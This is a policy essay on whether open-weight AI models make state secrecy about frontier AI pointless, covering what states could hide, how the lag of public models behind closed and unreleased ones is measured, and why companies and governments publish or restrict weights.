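# Do Open-Weight AI Models Make State Secrecy About Frontier AI Pointless?

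## What could a state keep secret about AI, and what do open weights take away?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies in China, the United States and Europe have published many such models since 2023, and by mid-2026 the best were only months behind the strongest closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. To keep frontier AI (the most capable AI that exists) secret, a government would build or take over such systems and restrict who may use them, study them or learn what they can do. Several American writers have proposed a project of this kind, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme, and China's government could order one too. The project's value would depend partly on how much of what the government kept secret was already available to download elsewhere.

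### Models, weights and degrees of openness

A large language model produces text, computer code or instructions for other software one small piece at a time. Its weights, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to billions or trillions of numerical dials, are close to random before training. The developer then runs enormous amounts of text through the model. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual one and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. When training ends, most of what the model can do is stored in those numbers, which the developer can save as a file.

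This first large pass over text is called pre-training. In post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that post-training can produce large gains in capability at low cost. Running the finished model is called inference. Every answer takes computing power, so a downloaded model is of little use to someone without the chips to run it.

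Customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT send in text and get text back, but never receive the weights. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its weights and also the training data and code that another team would need to rebuild it. Open-weight models lie in between, with the weights released but not everything needed to rebuild them. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) puts Meta's Llama and the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in this group, and gives OLMo and Pythia as examples of true open source. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between the two groups because Nvidia publishes much but not all of its training data. Many people call all of these "open source", but in *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object that the phrase overstates what outsiders receive, since nobody can reproduce a model from its weights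 alone.

Open weights usually come with a licence, and some licences forbid certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that these terms give developers much control. They point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

### Five things a state might hide

"Secret AI" can refer to the existence of a capability, the weights, the training recipe, the training data, or the uses and results of a model. These leak in different ways, and open-weight releases reduce the value of keeping some of them secret far more than others.

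The easiest secret to give away is that a capability exists, because one sentence can reveal it. The historian of science Shapin writes that Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, which was that such a weapon was possible at all. More recently, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) of much faster progress than they expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This stayed private from the summer of 2026 until December, although several companies and at least two government bodies knew. An open-weight release affects this kind of secret only by proving to everyone that its own level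 of capability is possible, so anything above that level can stay hidden.

A frontier model's weights are a file, which AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts in the range of terabytes. The article adds that copying the weights would be trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. A thief could then run or modify the model at once, without doing any research. But a state can keep the file inside a few guarded buildings with no outside network connection. Open weights published by others don't expose that file. They do lower its value, because a rival who can download something nearly as good gains less by stealing it.

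The training recipe is the data mix, code, settings and order of steps the developer used to make the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study a related category, "algorithmic insights", which excludes the raw data but includes techniques for running models well. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Stolen weights give a rival one model, whereas a stolen recipe helps with every model the rival trains afterwards, if it has the chips, data and engineers to use the recipe.

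Recipes are also hard to keep secret. Parts of them are in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation. The RAND team consulted 20 specialists, who rated spying through people, rather than computers, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. Estimates of how long a recipe stays valuable range from weeks to years, depending largely on when someone else finds the same idea. The publisher of an open-weight model may reveal part of its recipe but can keep much of it secret.

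Training data is different, because a state has records that no company holds, such as intercepted messages, satellite pictures and measurements from weapons tests. Other people's open weights don't reveal these records, but the state's own model could if it was trained on them. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* considers models whose weights contain nuclear information that users can retrieve. By the same reasoning, a state that trained a model on its secrets would have to guard the weights as closely as the original documents.

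A state could keep secret a model's uses and results, meaning the tasks that officials give it and the answers they get. It may not need a better model than everyone else to do this. Its analysts could download a public model, ask it a secret question on their own machines and keep the answer secret. But anyone else with the same weights and enough computing power could reach that answer too if they thought to ask. In July 2026, the news site Semafor described a similar commercial arrangement, in which AI companies would stop releasing their best models and use them privately to build software businesses. That would also prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, because outsiders would have no outputs to copy.

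A government that wanted to restrict all five would need a law that applies to private companies. Zhang and Henderson explain that under US nuclear law, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment of its creation, even if a student works it out alone. Other information becomes classified only when an official classifies it. Proposals for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, revive the "born secret" idea because private companies now produce most of the knowledge that such a project would aim to keep secret. For example, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that a commission that advises the US Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons,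 2026), however, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and an article in Lawfare proposes the broader Apollo moon programme as a model instead.

### The public floor and the margin

A little notation makes the dispute more exact. Take one field of work, such as finding flaws in software, and a scale that measures ability in it. At time t:

- F(t), the public floor, is the best capability among all models whose weights anyone has published up to t.
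- S(t) is the capability of the state's secret project.
- M(t) = S(t) − F(t) is the margin.

F cannot fall. It is a maximum over a set of published models, and that set only grows, because nobody can recall the copies. A government can order a website to delete a file, or fine companies that use it, and the copies on private disks will still run. Özcan and colleagues put it in three words: "no undo button". (F measures ability and not effect. Once programmers have repaired the flaws that a public model can find, the same ability does less damage.)

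F can rise even when no company decides to publish a model. Users improve public weights through fine-tuning or better software around the model, so each release should count at the best level anyone can get out of it. Leaks also raise F. In *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish discuss the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and, in January 2024, of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral.

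A state that has enough chips and is willing to run foreign software can always use the best public model, so its capability, S, is at least that model's capability, F. Secrecy about a model can protect only the margin S − F, because everything up to F is public, and this margin shrinks whenever public models improve faster than the secret one. Open weights also limit the state's lead over anyone with the hardware to run them. A rival state with that hardware has a capability, R, of at least F, so the lead S − R can never exceed S − F.

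Most published comparisons measure the lag in months between a closed model first reaching a level and an open-weight model matching it. The margin, which is how many points the closed model is ahead at a given time, also depends on the rate of progress. If both sides improve at a steady v points a year and the lag is L years, the margin is v × L. A six-month lag with progress of 10 points a year gives a margin of 5 points. If the lag shortens to four months but progress speeds up to 18 points a year, the margin grows to 6. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this point in *On Kimi K3*, which discusses an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. He guessed that the model was about six months behind the closed frontier, fewer than before, "but the months are denser now".

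These lags compare open weights only with closed models that companies have released, so they would leave out a secret project.

F and S also need a separate value for each field. Suppose the public can download two models, A and B, and a state has a secret one. The scores are invented.

| Field | Model A | Model B | Floor F | State S | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 80 | 60 | 80 | 82 | 2 |
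| Transcribing radio traffic | 40 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| Designing alloys | 51 | 50 | 51 | 90 | 39 |
| Average | 57 | 60 | 67 | 81 | 14 |

The state's model averages 81 and the best single public model averages 60, but an outsider can use A for software and B for radio. That leaves the state with almost nothing to protect in either field, and nearly all of its lead is in alloys. The value of that 39-point lead depends on the score a useful result requires. If designing a better turbine blade takes a score of 85, only the state can do it. If it takes 95, nobody can yet, and if it takes 45, anybody can.

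Real models are uneven in much the same way, even within the single field of cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a somewhat longer lag for open models on long, many-step attacks than on narrow hacking tasks.

### Three claims about the margin

The strong claim is that secrecy is pointless because public models will soon match whatever a state hides. Mims (2025) reports the views of two of its best-known advocates in *The Manhattan Project Was Secret. Should America's AI Work Be Too?* Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, called the advantage of closed models "short-lived" and said that OpenAI's secrecy would not stop others from catching up. The American investor Anjney Midha thinks that secrecy would harm the United States by cutting its laboratories off from a worldwide exchange of ideas. In Mims's example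 of that exchange, DeepSeek's engineers used a method that the American researcher Tim Dettmers had published in 2021 for training and running models on weaker hardware, then published details that Dettmers could learn from. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the measure of American leadership will be how far AI spreads through the economy, not any single frontier model.

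These arguments don't quite show that secrecy is pointless. Liang was talking about companies, and a short-lived advantage still helps while it lasts. Secrecy would be pointless only if the margin were negligible in every field that matters to a state, and if secret data and secret results added nothing. Midha's argument is a bigger problem for a secret project because it concerns S itself. Researchers who cannot talk to outsiders may make slower progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has an answer in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country that keeps 90 per cent of its speed and all of its secrets is better off than one that runs at full speed while rivals steal everything. That is right if the secrets hold and the slowdown is near 10 per cent, but he offers that figure as an illustration, not a measurement.

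Under the weak claim, secrecy protects a narrow set of things for a limited time. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a July 2026 essay about companies rather than states, comes close to this view. It argues that while open models trailed by at least six months, a company had good reason to restrict a new model for two months so that defenders could repair their software first. If the gap is now closer to five months, counted from the day a leading laboratory finishes pre-training, that window narrows, and withholding the model from well-meaning users may become the greater risk. The weak claim leaves room for a secret project with the modest aim of guarding particular capabilities for a few months at a time while planning for the day when everyone has them.

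The opposing view is that the margin may be small but still decides contests. Aschenbrenner writes that "even months of lead" on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could mean a decisive military advantage. He is thinking of AI that does AI research, which would make v in the formula above rise, so a constant lag of a few months would produce an ever larger margin. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists for their report, expect the advantage to be decisive and possibly permanent. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, has likened open-source AI to sharing the details of the Manhattan Project.

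The evidence so far is mixed for this camp. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that closed and open models would move much further apart, but open models' measured lag shortened between 2025 and 2026, at least in cybersecurity. The shorter lag does not settle the matter, for the reason Mowshowitz gives, and the measurements may not cover the stage of AI at issue in the hypothesis about self-accelerating research. The Harrises also challenge the simple version of the claim. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and conclude that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures them. In the notation above, R would then be close to S however low F was.

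Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the opposing claim to China. In a statement of July 2026, he said his main worry was that an authoritarian government might build models stronger than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority. He wrote that this danger doesn't depend on whether Chinese companies publish their weights, since the worst model may be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry. Scientific American reported that Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai that same month. Such a call is compatible with the secrecy Amodei fears, because a government in Beijing or in Washington can encourage its companies to publish good models and keep a better one for itself. Outsiders, who can measure only F, would have no direct way to tell.

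## How far behind the best closed models are the best public ones?

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a test. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten because researchers chose different tests and counted the days differently.

### Counting back from a score

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculated the lag for the newest models on 3 December. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the tests behind its better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models, at 337. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level on 1 September.

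By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag is counted from a fixed date, 1 September, so it grows by one day every day until someone publishes better weights. The new weights then match a more recent closed model, and the lag drops. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, so by 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind.

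The lag is therefore smallest on release day. If a new open leader arrived every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would swing between 64 and 164 days and average 114. The 100 days is an assumption, but about that long passed between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A state would care more about the average, because its secret project competes with public models every day, not only on release days.

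On 3 December the best released closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points ahead of Kimi and 45 ahead of Ergo. If no models were released for a month, this margin would stay the same, although the lag in time would grow by 30 days.

Raschka's figures give little sign that open-weight models are steadily catching up with closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

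### Averages over days and over tests

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

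Epoch's average lag of four months depends on how it defines "not significantly better". Because index scores are estimates, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times to see how much each score might vary. It treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, with a likely range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scores 153.5, with a range of 151 to 161. Gemini is probably better, but this generous rule may count the two as level. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

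Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. It estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take almost seven months, while four months would be worth fewer than 5 points. Six months is therefore a better starting point than Epoch's headline figure of four for converting its lag into a margin in points. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also arrived at about four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

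The choice of tests can change even the direction of the trend. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) starts from a chart shared on Twitter, which showed the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the prediction very seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while in most other fields it had risen somewhat. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's count was 93 days.

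In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think a single long trend line is a mistake, because a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once developers have mastered it. They instead split the history of language models into three periods, each with its own tests. In every period, a closed developer makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the reasoning period in September 2024. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say opened the period of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools).

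They conclude that the catching-up time halves with each period. But three periods make a short series, and the measure is how long open models take to match a particular closed model. Open models can do that sooner than before without getting any closer to the newest closed model, if closed models are also released more often. While open developers were trying to match Opus 4.5, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning period.

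### Public and private benchmarks

DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 Pro in April 2026, and estimates of its lag behind the best closed models range from about two to eight months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that DeepSeek's reported results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old. In its own tests, CAISI (2026) found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, estimates a lag of roughly three to six months, which is longer than its reported results suggest.

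CAISI's scores, in per cent of tasks solved, show where the disagreement comes from.

| Test | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Taken from a university's platform | 71 | 46 | 32 |
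| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |

DeepSeek's model is about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old, on the public mathematics and science tests, but it trails Opus by 16 or 17 points on the abstract puzzles and PortBench.

Leakage is one likely reason. Once someone publishes a benchmark, its questions and answers spread across the web, and developers may unintentionally include them in training data. The model then recalls some answers instead of working them out. Developers can also deliberately tune a model to a test by applying reinforcement learning to practice tasks built to resemble it closely, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do more of this tuning than closed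 ones, and gives that as a reason why its four-month estimate may be too short.

Leakage and tuning don't explain everything in the table. GPT-5.5 solves nearly everything in the mathematics and science tests, so a better model can't score much higher on them. The hacking challenges come from an existing platform, yet DeepSeek's model does badly on them too, perhaps because they are harder. Selection also matters, because DeepSeek chose which results to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any scores.

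CAISI combined its tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a more able model succeeds more often. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the record of successes and failures, then rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. At the pace of early 2026, a lag of eight months made a large difference on hard tasks.

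Like DeepSeek, other open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones. Around the middle of 2026, across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. These figures come from dividing each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of 5 per cent, and counting the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each step.

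Private tests have their own biases. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company, and faults in that company's setup can lower the models' scores. The gap between closed and open models will also look too wide if the developer of a closed model has had access to a supposedly private test. CAISI guarded against faulty hosting by running V4 Pro itself and first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

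I expect a state's own work to look more like the private tests, because nobody publishes practice questions for its intelligence analysis. Users report something similar. Cloutier and colleagues say their own staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on the benchmarks they chose. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, but largely to the limits of benchmarks.

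### The lag in cybersecurity

Government testers have looked most closely at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

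AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such networks, and when a model gets stuck halfway, the testers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. Testing by CAISI in the US supports the four-month result, also matching GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a model from February 2026. In overall ability, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a six-month gap.

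Although the lag was short, CAISI's full assessment judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In April, two of those models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI took its measurements before open models were due to match those jumps, and it warned that its result could not predict whether they would.

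By October Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. The lag of six to seven months that Barry reports for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is based on this comparison. By then the best closed model had scored 171.

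On one test, the same model seemed to have no lag. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn flaws into working attacks. The CyberGym result is compatible with an overall lag, because the benchmark covers one skill and Chinese developers have been tuning their models for security work. Epoch's figure is also from October, so it includes two months that had not yet passed in August. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores behind that figure rest on only a few tests, which makes it less reliable.

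Data is also scarce in other specialised fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, an estimate based on 60 photographs of three pieces. A government interested in radar or metallurgy would find even less data.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, and Epoch names unreleased models as another reason why its estimate of the lag may be too short. Epoch's data include a Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, which is marked "Unreleased" and has no index score.

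OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published in August 2025, Delaney and Acharya (2025) described an OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but would not reach the public for months. They wrote that companies spend months testing and refining every major model internally before releasing it, and have a growing motive to keep the best ones for their own research. Delays can also be short. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone on 13 October, though the model must have existed for some time before 30 September.

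Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 in June. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level in December, 175 days after that release. If Anthropic already had that level of ability in February, Ergo was as many as 289 days behind, or nine and a half months. This is an upper limit, because Anthropic probably kept improving the model before release, and the February date is itself a guess.

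The gap seems to have been large again at the end of 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said both companies held models far more powerful than any they had released, and that some colleagues wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good. The sources are anonymous and have views about what should happen, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Such results show that a stronger model exists, but they don't give it a score on Raschka's or Epoch's scale.

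The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the distance to grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel 2026) bases this mostly on the effort a release takes. The company has to build filters against misuse, design a product, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for jobs such as making slides, none of which helps it build the next model. If AI speeds up AI research, that diversion holds the company back more, and each month of delay also means a bigger difference in ability. The record up to the summer of 2026 doesn't show longer delays, since a delay of 114 days is about half of GPT-4's 218. But two cases are weak evidence, and the debates that Mills describes came later.

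For a secret state project, the unreleased models add a second part to the margin. Write C for the ability of the best released closed model. Then, in the notation of the previous section:

S − F = (C − F) + (S − C)

Published studies estimate C − F. The rest of the margin, S − C, depends on how the state gets its model. If it takes over a leading company's best unreleased model, it gains that company's head start. If the measured lag is six months and the company has held the model back for another 114 days, the model would be about ten months ahead of the public floor. At 14 ECI points a year, that equals nearly 12 points, compared with the 8 that Epoch measured. Other figures from this section would give a lead of six to fifteen months. If the state instead starts a new laboratory with less experienced staff, S could be lower than C, and the margin would be smaller than the published one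 or vanish.

Open-weight developers also hold models back. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. An American or Chinese project's lead over the best public models may therefore overstate its lead over the other country.

A state can measure its own margin over public models better than outsiders can. It can download the best public models and run them beside its secret one on unpublished tasks, which removes most of the problems with leakage and tuning. For a fair comparison, it would have to give the public models good supporting software and some extra training for the task. AISI did no special tuning of this kind and thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do.

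## Who publishes near-frontier weights, and can governments stop them?

Publicly available models keep getting more capable because a few companies keep publishing the weights of models that are very expensive to train. By late 2026, the strongest of these models were Chinese. Neither the Chinese nor the US government had banned such releases outright, but both had started to control where advanced models could go.

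### Why companies give weights away

For two years the best-known publisher was Meta, the owner of Facebook. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, the way its phone apps had to follow Apple's rules, and he expected outside developers to make Llama better and cheaper to run. But many developers were disappointed by Llama 4 when it came out in April 2025, and that July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. By December 2026 the best American open-weight model came from Amazon.

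OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, but it was weaker than the closed models OpenAI sold. Other American publishers make their money from computing. Nvidia gives away Nemotron and sells the chips that run it. Amazon publishes Ergo and rents out computers on which customers can run almost any model. Microsoft rents out computers too, so its commercial interest is also in line with the industry letter it published, in which the measure of American leadership is how widely AI spreads.

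Chinese developers started from a weaker position. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Z.ai's director of product, Li Zixuan, said that DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 changed managers' minds there. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li said. He meant that free weights make a company famous, and some of the people they attract will then pay it to run the model for them. He also thought Z.ai could enter the American market only by releasing weights, because customers there would not accept a Chinese company's online service. Customers who download the weights can run them on their own machines without sending data to China.

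Publishing a model's weights also lets other firms supply the computing power to run it. A company with a popular closed model has to answer every request on chips that it owns or rents. Once it publishes the weights, cloud companies and large customers can run the model on their own chips. This helps Chinese companies more than American ones, because American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that start-ups with so few chips struggle to serve their users and train the next model at the same time.

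A company that publishes its model weights can still earn some income from them. Moonshot asks outside companies that host its models for a share of their revenue, and Alibaba has copied the idea.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing its best models. It runs a huge cloud business, so it can serve its own models and use them to attract customers for other services. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster thinks was a business decision, then returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Cheung and Wang report that in January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to release all the weights and managers who cared more about revenue from selling access. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, keeps its Doubao models closed. A Chinese company that can afford to serve its own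 users seems to have less reason to publish its weights.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to let Chinese developers publish their weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, and better models win more users. By March 2026, other people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware to a popular model without asking its developer. That matters because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

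Diplomacy also plays a part. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, through which China promises to help poorer countries with AI. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can also run a published model offline, even on secret data, with no risk that its developer will cut them off.

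### The most permissive capable developer sets the floor

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model was exceptionally large for one that a company gives away, with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly the number of weights) according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). In blind tests by software developers, K3 beat every rival at building the parts of websites that users see. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

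American companies could have kept every one of their own models closed that month without changing the result. The public floor F(t) is a maximum over developers. If P_d(t) is the level of the best model that developer d has published by time t, then

F(t) = max over d of P_d(t)

A government can stop developers within its reach from publishing the weights of better models, but this slows the progress of the best open-weight models only if one of those developers would otherwise have released a model that surpassed them. Stopping a developer that has only mediocre models, or that doesn't publish weights anyway, makes no difference.

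Raschka's scores for 3 December 2026 show how unequal this makes the two governments' power to lower the floor. If Washington had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, the floor would have stayed at Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, and an American secret project would have gained no extra lead. If Beijing had forbidden Moonshot to publish K3.1 Pro, the floor would have fallen to Ergo's 323 or a little above it, depending on what else was available. Anthropic's margin would then have grown from 31 points to at most 45, and the lag from 93 days to at most 177, giving an American secret project up to 84 more days of lead.

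These are overall scores. If Ergo was the best public model in a particular field, a ban on publishing it would have widened the margin in that field. Restricting publication is also more feasible because few companies can train a model at this level. To slow the improvement of public models, governments would have to restrain perhaps a dozen developers. But nearly all attempts so far have concerned exports or foreign users, and only some of them apply to publication.

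### American controls on closed models

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a model's export when foreigners can download a better one.

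In the notation above, the rule applied only to models above F. That limit would have risen each time somebody published a stronger model, so a file that needed a licence one month might have needed none the next. But developers controlled this limit, because an American company could take its own model out of the rule's scope by publishing it. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement by August 2026. They cite Zhang Huibin and another Chinese scholar, Xu Lei, who saw an opportunity in American law. In the two scholars' reading, uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication, so Chinese models can spread around the world through an American website and American regulators can't block them.

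On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government certain advanced models before release. Officials may then take up to 30 days to check them for national security risks, especially in hacking. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly creates no licence or approval requirement. It provides for benchmarks to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", but by the end of June the government had not published the definitions, standards or procedures. Companies can decline to take part, and the order gives the US government no power over Moonshot or Z.ai.

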